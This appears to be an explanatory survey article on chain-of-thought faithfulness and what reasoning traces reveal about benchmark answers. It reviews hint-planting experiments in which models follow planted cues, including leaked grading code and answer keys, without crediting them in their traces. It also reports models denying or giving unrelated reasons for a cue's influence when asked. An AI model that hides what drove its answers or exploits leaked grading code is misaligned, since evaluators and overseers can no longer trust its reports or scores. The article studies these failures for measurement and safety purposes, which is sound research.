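# Chain-of-thought faithfulness as evidence of how models reach benchmark answers

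## Reasoning traces, benchmark scores and the meaning of faithfulness

Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how accurately the text a language model writes on the way to an answer represents the process that produced the answer. This text is called a chain of thought (CoT) or reasoning trace. Early users got models to write one by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long trace before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check.

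A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Faithfulness matters to people who test models because the score doesn't show how the model reached its answers, while a reasoning trace seems to. Experiments since 2023 have shown that traces can omit what influenced an answer. So even if a model gets a physics question right and its trace contains a correct derivation, the model may not have used that derivation to reach its answer.

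### How a model produces a trace and then an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The trace and the answer both come out of this loop. Write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer. As Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set it out, the model samples the trace given the prompt, and then samples the answer given the prompt and the trace together:

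$$C \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid P), \qquad A \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid P, C)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The important detail is that $P$ appears in the second expression too. The prompt is still there when the model has finished its trace, and in a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) the tokens of the answer can draw directly on the tokens of the question. So there are two routes by which the prompt can influence the answer:

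```
prompt ─────► trace ─────► answer
   │                          ▲
   └──────────────────────────┘
```

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses this picture to define reasoning as faithful when the information that matters for the answer travels along the upper route. When a model relies on the lower route, the trace can look sensible and agree with the answer without representing the computation that produced it.

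There are good reasons to expect models to use the upper route to compute their answers. One pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it cannot run a search whose length depends on the problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain that written steps get around this limit because the model records partial results that later passes build on. They cite Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical result that an idealized transformer with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, on an input of length $n$, can simulate any Turing-machine computation of $t(n)$ steps. But this result only establishes what a trace makes possible. On an easy item, the model may not need written steps, but it will often write them anyway.

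A reasoning trace can come before an answer without causing it. In one model, the prompt might lead to the trace and the trace to the answer, while in another the prompt might lead separately to both. Both models would print a sensible trace followed by a matching answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) relies on the general principle that different causal structures can produce the same observations but respond differently to interventions. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

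*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) turns this into two quantities with the help of causal mediation analysis, a technique for splitting a total effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. The experimenters take a question and an altered version of it (in one example "Neptune" replaces "Vulcan") and have a model write a trace for each. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the question stays the same and the trace comes from the altered version:

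$$IE = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}]$$

The first subscript marks the version of the question, and the second marks the version of the trace. The direct effect is the change in the answer that does not pass through the trace, and the indirect effect is the change that does. An answer can show both effects, which is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### What a benchmark score stands for

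People mostly care about a model's answers to exam questions because of what they suggest about questions that are not on the exam. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) compares benchmarks with psychological tests. Both aim to measure a construct, meaning an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, through performance on tasks that the test's builders assume reflect it. The theory of when performance supports conclusions about a construct is older for tests of people, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls it substantially more mature than its machine-learning counterpart.

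The reference text for that theory is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish jointly. Its 2014 edition defines validity as how well theory and evidence back up a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation, and the same test can support one interpretation but not another. The Standards group the evidence by source: the test's content, test takers' response processes, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

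Response-process evidence, the source that bears on traces, concerns the "fit between the construct and the detailed nature of the performance or response" that test-takers actually engage in. The Standards give the example of a test of mathematical reasoning, where it matters whether test-takers reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that works only on those items. Researchers can ask people about their strategies, keep successive drafts of a written answer, or record eye movements and response times.

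*Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) describes a study of an adult proficiency test in Massachusetts. A high score should reflect skill in mathematics and reading, but examinees might have guessed without reading the items. The researchers measured response times and used the results to reject the guessing hypothesis. Studies like this are rare: Padilla and Benítez cite a review in which only 1.8% of validity papers examined response processes, and their own search of the literature since 1999 found 63 papers.

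A language model's reasoning trace seems to save researchers the work of finding out how a test-taker reached an answer, because it gives a written account for every item. Such evidence is also needed more for models than for people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a model may answer correctly by retrieving similar training examples, so even a correct answer is ambiguous evidence of understanding. Poor scores are ambiguous too, because researchers may take them for a missing ability when they come from how the model splits text into tokens or from some other artifact of the test.

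Correct answers may be enough for some uses of a benchmark score, whatever process produced them. According to the Standards, if the construct concerns only whether someone solved the problem, and several routes lead to the solution, the argument need not include claims about response processes. A user who wants correct answers to questions much like the benchmark's can therefore disregard the process. This is harder to justify for someone who reports the score as a measure of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues observe that developers' announcements routinely present benchmarks as tests of "graduate-level" or "mathematical" reasoning and then report only accuracy.

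### Faithfulness, plausibility, completeness and correctness

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from work on older explanation methods, such as heat-maps that mark the input words that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They also admitted that the field had no formal definition, because it is unclear what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Researchers instead test for properties they would expect a faithful explanation to have. One counterexample can show that a method is sometimes unfaithful, but proving that it is faithful would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

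Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that it was unproductive to ask whether an explanation is faithful, yes or no. An explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information, and they expected that nobody would ever find a strictly faithful one. They proposed grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space, down to single inputs. An evaluator examining one benchmark item needs a grade for that item, which an average over the benchmark does not provide.

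*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility, since a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They imagined a heat-map tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The tool would help people make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. A tidy reasoning trace could likewise help people judge an answer without showing how the model reached it.

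*Logical correctness* is whether the steps in a trace are sound. Nwadike and colleagues call this validity, which is different from the validity of a test score, and stress that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. A reader can often check correctness from the text alone, by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, whereas checking faithfulness takes experiments on the model.

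*Completeness* is the degree to which a trace includes everything that influenced the answer. Jia and colleagues express it as $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. They also require a trace to be sufficient, meaning that it leaves little uncertainty about the answer ($H(A \mid C)$ is low), and necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. Post-hoc rationalization, or reasoning written to support an answer already settled, can be sufficient without being necessary.

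Researchers disagree about how completeness relates to faithfulness. Jia and colleagues count a trace as faithful only if it is also complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that traces that never mention a hint in the prompt can still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer, so an omission does not prove that the trace had no influence. Using separate terms for the two properties avoids settling this disagreement by definition.

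One of these properties can easily be present without another. For example, a user might ask whether 91 is a prime number (it is not, since 7 × 13 = 91) and add a guess that it is.

| Property | A trace with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | "91 is odd, and odd numbers are prime, so yes." The model did use that rule, with some help from the user's guess, which the trace leaves out. |
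| Plausibility | "I tried 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides 91, so yes." The model copied the user's guess. |
| Completeness | "The user guessed yes, which I ignored. 9 + 1 = 11, so yes." The guess was the only influence, and the trace includes it but denies its role. |
| Logical correctness | "$2^{90}$ leaves remainder 64 on division by 91, so no." The test is sound, though opaque to most readers, and the model had recalled the answer from its training data. |

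### One item, three ways to the right answer

Suppose a benchmark of multi-step quantitative reasoning includes this invented item. A tank holds 240 litres. A pump fills it in 6 hours and a drain empties it in 8. If both run at once, how long does the empty tank take to fill? The options are (A) 14 hours, (B) 24 hours, (C) 7 hours and (D) 2 hours. The model correctly answers B, and its trace reads: "The pump adds 40 litres an hour and the drain removes 30. The net gain is 10 litres an hour, and 240 ÷ 10 = 24."

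In the first case the model derived the answer, using the 40 and the 30 in the trace to get the 10, and the 10 to get the 24. If an experimenter changed the 30 to 20 and let the model continue, the answer would become 12 hours.

In the second case, the training data included a web page with the item and its answer key. The familiar wording made B the likely answer before the model wrote the first word of the trace, and the derivation played no part in producing that answer. If the numbers were changed but the wording kept, this model might well still answer 24.

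In the third case, the script that assembled the prompt left the answer key in a header, as a tag ending in "B". The model took its answer from the tag and wrote the same derivation to support it. If the tag had ended in "C", the model would have answered 7 hours, probably with a derivation to match.

All three cases earn the same point, but they support very different predictions about the next tank problem. The score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to test only in the first case. The other two are shortcuts that reach the right answer without using that ability.

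Real cases will be less clear-cut, since a model may partly remember an item and also do some of the arithmetic. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that familiarity is a matter of degree. A model that has seen three grade-school maths problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by pattern. Recall is not always a shortcut, because it is the ability that a test of knowledge measures. The paper quotes an item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which even a person could hardly answer without having met the term.

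An unfaithful trace is also different from a shortcut. A model could work out the net rate internally and reach B before writing the derivation. Its trace would be post-hoc, but the model would have solved the item as intended. Conversely, a faithful trace can record a shortcut, for example "the header gives the key as B".

The evaluator sees the prompt, the trace and the letter B, and must judge how much the trace should raise her confidence that the model worked out the net rate. If models that recalled the answer or took it from a cue always wrote this same neat derivation, the trace would add no evidence beyond the correct answer. If they usually left some sign in the trace, such as a skipped step or a mention of the tag, a clean trace would be good evidence that the model worked out the rate. Reading traces from an ordinary benchmark run can't settle which is closer to the truth, because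 the reader doesn't know what influenced the answer, whereas an experimenter who deliberately puts the cue in the prompt does.

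## Experiments that plant a hint in the question

Researchers test whether a cue like the answer tag in the tank problem changes a model's answer by planting one and asking the same item with and without it. They then check whether the trace mentions the cue.

### How the experiment works

An experimenter asks the model a benchmark question without a hint and records its answer, say "(B) 24 hours". She then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (C). She drops the case if the model still answers B, since the hint had no visible effect, or if it moves to A or D, since the hint did not point there. If the model moves to C, she checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

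The mention rate is the share of these moves in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Let $h$ be the hinted answer, $a_u$ the model's answer without the hint and $a_h$ its answer with the hint. In the notation of *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), the rate is:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\#\{a_u \neq h,\; a_h = h,\; \text{trace credits } h\}}{\#\{a_u \neq h,\; a_h = h\}}$$

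The denominator includes only the hints that worked, so the rate does not show how often hints work. The same paper puts a model inside a program that deletes the hint and asks again whenever the explanation does not credit the hint. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt then returns to $a_u$, which removes the case from the denominator. The system gets a perfect score of 1, although the model inside it has not changed.

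Experimenters also have to choose between right and wrong hints. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without help, so a switch to the hinted answer is hard to attribute to the model's own errors. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model that guesses among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* picks the hinted option at random from those the model did not choose, so the hint can be right when the model was wrong.

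Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The features shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning traces did not mention them.

### Anthropic's test of Claude and DeepSeek R1

Much of the later work copies *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that non-experts could not easily guess the answers.

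Some of the hints were correct and others were deliberately wrong. They came in six types. In the table, X stands for the hinted option.

| Hint type | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that the user, or a Stanford professor, favours X |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, written by the experimenters but presented as the model's own, that gives X |
| Visual pattern | Ten worked examples in which a black square marks one option, and then the real question with a square beside X |
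| Metadata | A block of data about the question, with X in the answer field |
| Grader hacking | The code of a checking function that accepts only X |
| Unethical information | A message that the model has gained unauthorized access to a system and that the answer is X |

A model's answer can change between two runs by chance. If it changes to the hinted option, the hint appears to have caused the change, and the trace looks unfaithful for not mentioning it, even though the hint had no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore normalized the score, assuming that chance switches spread evenly over the options the model had not chosen.

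Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions with and without a hint. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option 100 times and to one of the two remaining options 40 times. Those 40 switches average 20 per option, so about 20 of the switches to the hinted option were probably chance, and the hint probably caused about 80. If 24 of the 100 traces mention the hint, the raw acknowledgment rate is 24%, but the corrected rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%.

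Averaged over the hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that includes the unauthorized-access message, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In one example, Claude answered D to the question without a hint and C when the metadata pointed to C, but its trace did not mention the metadata.

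Chen and colleagues counted these omissions as unfaithful, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes that interpretation. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting was contrived, that multiple-choice quizzes differ from real tasks, and that it tested models from only two developers. The questions may also have been too easy to require written reasoning. If so, models might reveal more on problems they can solve only by writing out their reasoning.

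### Right and wrong hints on thirty models

Anthropic later reported that this test no longer suited its newer models. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and safety, the company wrote that the model used such clues much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings "essentially not at all". In the later card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness.

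Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, checked this in 2026 by rerunning the experiment with all six types of hint on thirty models: ten Claude models, fourteen closed models from OpenAI and Google, and six open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered all 198 questions in GPQA's hardest subset, and most also answered 250 or 500 questions from MMLU.

Every model still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older models Chen and colleagues had tested, but far more often than the system cards suggested. They followed wrong hints much less often than right ones. A wrong opinion from the user had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas a wrong answer in leaked grading code affected it more than any other wrong hint.

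The models' traces were less likely to mention right hints than wrong ones. Redwood counted a trace as faithful only if it mentioned the hint and depended on it to reach the answer. By that standard, all thirty models' traces were faithful more often with wrong hints than with right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

Part of this gap comes from models correcting their own mistakes. A right hint can only change the answer on an item that the model got wrong without it, and the model will sometimes solve such an item on a second attempt anyway. When Redwood asked these items again without a hint, Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Such corrections match the hint but aren't caused by it, so there is no influence to report in the trace. The normalization of Chen and colleagues does not remove them, because it assumes that chance switches spread evenly, while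 these concentrate on the right answer.

Redwood therefore sampled each of these items five times without the hint and dropped every item that the model solved at least once, about 41% of the total. The median gap fell to 19 points, but all thirty models still had a gap.

Requiring the trace to depend on the hint could also have widened the gap. A trace might mention a correct hint and then give a sound derivation, and a judge could reasonably conclude that the answer came from the derivation. When Redwood counted any mention of the hint, the median gap was 21 points. Redwood made these two checks separately, so the gap may be smaller still with both applied.

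The exact size should be treated with caution for other reasons too. Apart from Sonnet 4.5, which answered the full MMLU pool of 2,994 items, models had only 14 to 63 eligible MMLU items for right hints. Users see only a summary of the newest closed models' reasoning, so Redwood had to judge the summary. An automated system did most of the work, based on ideas from a human researcher who was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. The consistent direction across thirty models is stronger evidence than any single model's rate.

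### Why the right hints matter most for benchmarks

A shortcut inflates a benchmark score only if it leads to right answers. If the header of the tank problem contains a wrong key and the model follows it, the score goes down. If the key is right, the model gains a point on every item it would otherwise have missed. Experiments with right hints test these same items, because they count a case only when the model's answer without the hint differs from the hint. The mention rate for right hints is therefore a better guide than the rate for wrong hints to how often a trace would show that the model used a leaked answer.

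Many experiments use only wrong hints when they measure how often traces mention the hint, because a switch from a right answer to a wrong one is easier to attribute to the hint. An evaluator who uses this rate for a suspected leak will probably overestimate how often traces mention the leak.

One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's working. If the trace has reached 24 hours and the hint points to 7, the model has to explain the change, and the hint is an obvious explanation to cite. With a correct hint, the model can write a derivation that reaches the hinted answer with no gap to explain.

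Two other experiments also found that models often rely on useful hints without mentioning them. *Unspoken Hints* gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Flash hints on mathematics and logic problems. Correct hints raised accuracy, especially on harder benchmarks. The models often used a bare answer without mentioning it, but they frequently mentioned a hint written as an equation. Hints that looked like leaked data raised accuracy, and the models tended to leave them unmentioned, while they tended to acknowledge hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A leaked answer key is usually both a bare answer and leaked data, the two kinds of hint that models are least likely to mention in a trace.

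Young's *Lie to Me* also reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That difference is far larger than Redwood's median gap. The experiment tested only one model and used a different type of question, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### How the choice of judge changes the rate

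Redwood could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' results for R1. In its runs, R1 followed wrong hints far less often, and its traces appeared much more faithful. In case the hosting company had served an altered version of the model, Redwood ran a sample of the items through a second company. The results matched. Redwood could not explain why R1 followed fewer hints.

The difference in faithfulness may come partly from the judge model that labels each trace. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from about the time of the original experiment, labelled Redwood's transcripts, R1's faithfulness rate was close to the published one. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled considerably more of the same transcripts as faithful.

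One of those transcripts shows how two judges can reasonably disagree. In the question, an 87-year-old patient who understands her condition refuses insulin. Most of R1's trace is an argument that doctors should respect her refusal, which is option C. The trace also refers several times to leaked grading code that accepts only B, and at one point includes a proposal to go along with B "for the sake of the exercise". It ends in favour of C, but R1's final answer is B. Opus 4.8 rated the trace faithful because it mentions the code and its independent reasoning had favoured C. Claude 3 Opus rated it unfaithful because its reasoning rejects the code and ends at a different answer from the one R1 gave.

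Young ran a larger experiment, giving 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 items, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA, with wrong hints of the same six types. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding the visual-pattern hints, which he left out of the main analysis. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 did so in 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported.

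Young suggests three reasons for the difference. His hints were more explicit, the R1 model he used through an online service may have changed since the original test, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. His hints also all pointed to wrong answers, while Chen and colleagues mixed right and wrong ones. Given the gap Redwood found, this alone would tend to raise his rate.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) isolates the effect of the judge by applying three labelling methods to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, and found mentions of the hint in 74.4% of traces. The second ran the same search and sent traces without a match to a panel of three judge models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged whether the hint was a reason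 for the answer, and found that it was in 69.7% of traces. The table compares the second and third methods.

| Hint type | Cases | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The sycophancy row shows the problem most clearly. In 883 of those cases, the patterns-plus-panel method found a mention that Sonnet 4 did not accept, while the reverse happened in only 2. If a trace includes the professor's opinion and then a separate argument for the same option, a word search counts it as a mention, but a judge may decide that the opinion was not the stated reason. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two labellers always agree, was 0.06 for sycophancy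 and 0.42 for grader hacking.

The choice of method also changes how hint types and models rank. Sycophancy hints are the most often mentioned type under one method and the second least often mentioned under the other. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first among the twelve models under patterns plus panel and seventh under Sonnet 4. The companion paper's figures do not support the claim in *Lie to Me* that the ranking of models is stable across the two methods.

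Neither Young nor Redwood had correct labels to check the judges against, so their results cannot show which judge is right. A mention rate is therefore most useful for comparing hints or models under the same judge, as in Redwood's comparison of right and wrong hints.

An evaluator also needs to know whether the judge read the reasoning trace or only the final answer, because final answers leave out most mentions of the hint. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found mentions in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and zero.

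### Asking the model about the hint

If a trace does not mention a hint, an evaluator might ask the model about it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tried this with 11 models on MMLU items, using only wrong hints. After each answer, Mehta asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. With ordinary instructions, 20.7% of the original responses mentioned the hint, while in 99.4% of the follow-up replies the model said it had noticed it. The 20.7% is not comparable with the mention rates above, because it is a share of all hinted items, including those where the model ignored the hint.

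Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them. Follow-up questions look less useful, though, in the cases where a hint changed the outcome. Among the responses that followed a hint without mentioning it, Mehta classed 317 as denials in the follow-up and 65 as admissions. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 99.4%, which leaves only about a dozen replies that denied noticing a hint. Perhaps most of the 317 acknowledged the hint but denied that it had influenced them. If so, a follow-up question would show that the model had read the hint, but rarely that it had used it.

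In a separate comparison, instructing the models in advance to look for hints raised mentions of the hints from 51.4% to 86.4%. However, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed the wrong hint 53.2% of the time instead of 29.5%. Adding this instruction to a benchmark would therefore change the performance the evaluator wanted to explain.

Mehta also found that the same instruction led to reports of hints in 68.2% of prompts that contained none. This figure may be too high, because he detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which would also match a statement that there were no hints. He did not check the labels against human judgement.

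Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint into the trace. They asked R1 and two Qwen models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a reason to leave him out at the start of the trace, written as if by the model. The expected name remained in only 7% to 44% of the lists, depending on the model and the reason, which shows that text in a trace can change an answer.

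Hao and colleagues next asked the models why the name was missing. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies. When the reason was milder, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name, they disclosed it in 14.2% to 70.9%. The other replies usually gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The question followed every run with a planted line, apparently including those in which the name had stayed on the list, so the rates probably understate disclosure somewhat. These lists have no right answers, but the results suggest that an explanation given on request can be less informative than the trace it is supposed to explain.

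### Hints that arrive through tools

In the experiments so far, the hint is in the question or the trace. Many newer benchmarks test agents, meaning models that search the web, open files and run programs to complete a task. In these benchmarks, a leaked answer could reach the model in a search result or a file.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the route by which a cue reaches the model matters. They gave 15 open-weight models opinion questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue to the user's own views. The identically worded cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output. Some cues stated the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

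Among answers that followed the cue, Gema and colleagues counted only the traces that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference.

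A low rate does not always mean that many answers follow cues silently. OLMo's traces rarely recorded a decision to follow a cue from a tool, but the model rarely followed such cues in the first place. To account for this, the experimenters multiplied the share of answers that followed the cue by the share of those answers whose traces left out the decision:

$$\text{silent following} = \text{share that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that state the decision})$$

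Every model had a higher rate of silent following for cues from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The experimenters labelled the traces with Claude Haiku 4.5 and repeated the analysis with GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge. Rates of stated decisions were higher for every model in the repeat analysis, but the main findings held.

Instructing models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the difference between routes on seven models and widened it on four. In some cases it narrowed because models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so, which is no improvement for someone reading the trace.

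The experimenters wrote the tool calls themselves, and the cues concerned opinions, so the difference may not be the same size for an agent that finds an answer key while working on a benchmark item. The result is still a reason to measure mention rates in agent benchmarks rather than assume they match those from ordinary prompts.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read whole transcripts and score how much each answer had been tailored to a preference. With the trace included, the probability that it scored a transcript that followed a cue above one that did not was 0.71 to 0.73. Guessing would give 0.5. Including the trace raised the probability by at most 0.019 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

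## What it means when a trace leaves out a hint that mattered

In the hint experiments, models often switched to the hinted answer without giving the hint as a reason in their traces. Some researchers take this as a reason not to treat traces as explanations. Others think a trace can leave out the hint and still be an accurate, if partial, account of how the model reached its answer.

### Incomplete or false

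Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace does not explain an answer unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful trace. Each step should be relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer should depend on the steps. The trace should be complete, with every critical cause of the answer but not necessarily every internal computation. The reasoning should also be sound, though they hold this condition less firmly because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

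Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also falsely gives the sum of the sides as 32 cm. A model might work out the hypotenuse correctly, copy the wrong total from the prompt and answer 32 without mentioning where it came from. A reader would probably take this for an addition error. Barez and colleagues classify traces that hide a cue in this way as "actively misleading", because such traces describe a process that did not produce the answer. They judge a trace that omits a memorized shortcut less harshly, calling it "lossy, not false".

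Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava responded to an earlier, 2025 version of this paper in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A transformer spreads its computation over many components, while a trace is a single sequence of text, so any trace has to be selective. They argue that counting every trace that omits the hint as unfaithful confuses an incomplete account with a false one. The mention rate measures how often a model reports an influence the experimenter already knows about, not whether the rest of the trace matches what decided the answer.

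Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument about the definition. They only require a trace to include critical causes, and a hint that changes the answer is surely critical. Zaman and Srivastava's stronger point is that an omitted hint leaves open whether the written steps affected the answer, a question that experiments can test. The current version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* does not address this point. In a one-sentence reply, it concedes that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness and calls any notable degree of unfaithfulness a dangerous risk.

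### Whether the written steps affected the answer

Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint experiment on three small instruction-tuned models, gemma-3-4b, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. They used multiple-choice questions from OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata field or black squares. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, about 80% or more of the traces in which the model switched its answer did not credit the hint. With metadata and black squares, nearly all of these traces left it out.

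The researchers checked their judge model against their own reading of 100 traces. Their agreement figures imply that they found about 16 traces that credited the hint and the judge found about 14, with only 5 traces in both sets. The judge's overall rate was therefore about right, but its label on any single trace was unreliable. They later repeated their main tests using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and the results barely changed.

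They then applied two other tests to the traces that the hint test had flagged as unfaithful. In the filler test, they replaced the trace with three dots and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. In the unlearning test, they trained the model to forget one step at a time and counted the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer the model gave without a trace. This test only works when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. The table shows their total counts across all datasets and hints.

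| Model | Flagged by the hint test | Faithful by the filler test | Faithful by the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 4,570 of 4,910 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 of 755 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 of 2,538 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |

The low number of usable cases for Llama-3-8B comes largely from traces that were empty or contained only end-of-text markers. The hint test had flagged these too, although an empty trace gives no account that could be true or false. Results also differed widely between settings, which the totals don't show. For example, none of gemma's 83 flagged traces on StrategyQA with the professor hint passed either test.

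These results show that a trace can affect the answer even when it leaves out the hint. They are weaker evidence that the traces are accurate. If a model writes a bad argument for the hinted option and then relies on it, the trace passes the filler test even if it misrepresents the reasons for the answer. "Faithful" here means that the answer depended on the trace, which is only one of Barez and colleagues' four conditions.

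A trace can also easily pass the unlearning test by chance. On ARC-Easy with the professor hint, making gemma forget a step changed about 7.5% of its answers to other questions. If its answer to the tested question were as likely to change, a four-step trace would pass by chance about 27% of the time, and 34% of gemma's traces passed in that setting. The two Llama models' pass rates are mostly too high for chance to explain.

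### Sampling many traces for the same item

If a model omits the hint because each trace includes only some of what influenced the answer, other traces for the same item should sometimes mention it. If the model never reports that kind of influence, sampling more traces won't reveal it. To distinguish these cases, Zaman and Srivastava adapted a measure from code generation, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempted programs works.

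For each item, they drew 128 traces with the hint in the prompt. Let $n$ be the number that ended at the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that credited the hint. Then faithful@k is the chance that $k$ traces drawn from the $n$ include at least one that credits the hint, averaged over items:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{items}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

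The fraction is the chance that all $k$ traces omit the hint. Suppose ten traces for the tank problem end at the hinted answer and two of them credit the professor. A single trace then has a 0.2 chance of crediting the professor. There are 210 ways to choose four traces from the ten, and 70 of them include only traces that omit the professor, so faithful@4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. By the same calculation, faithful@8 is about 0.98.

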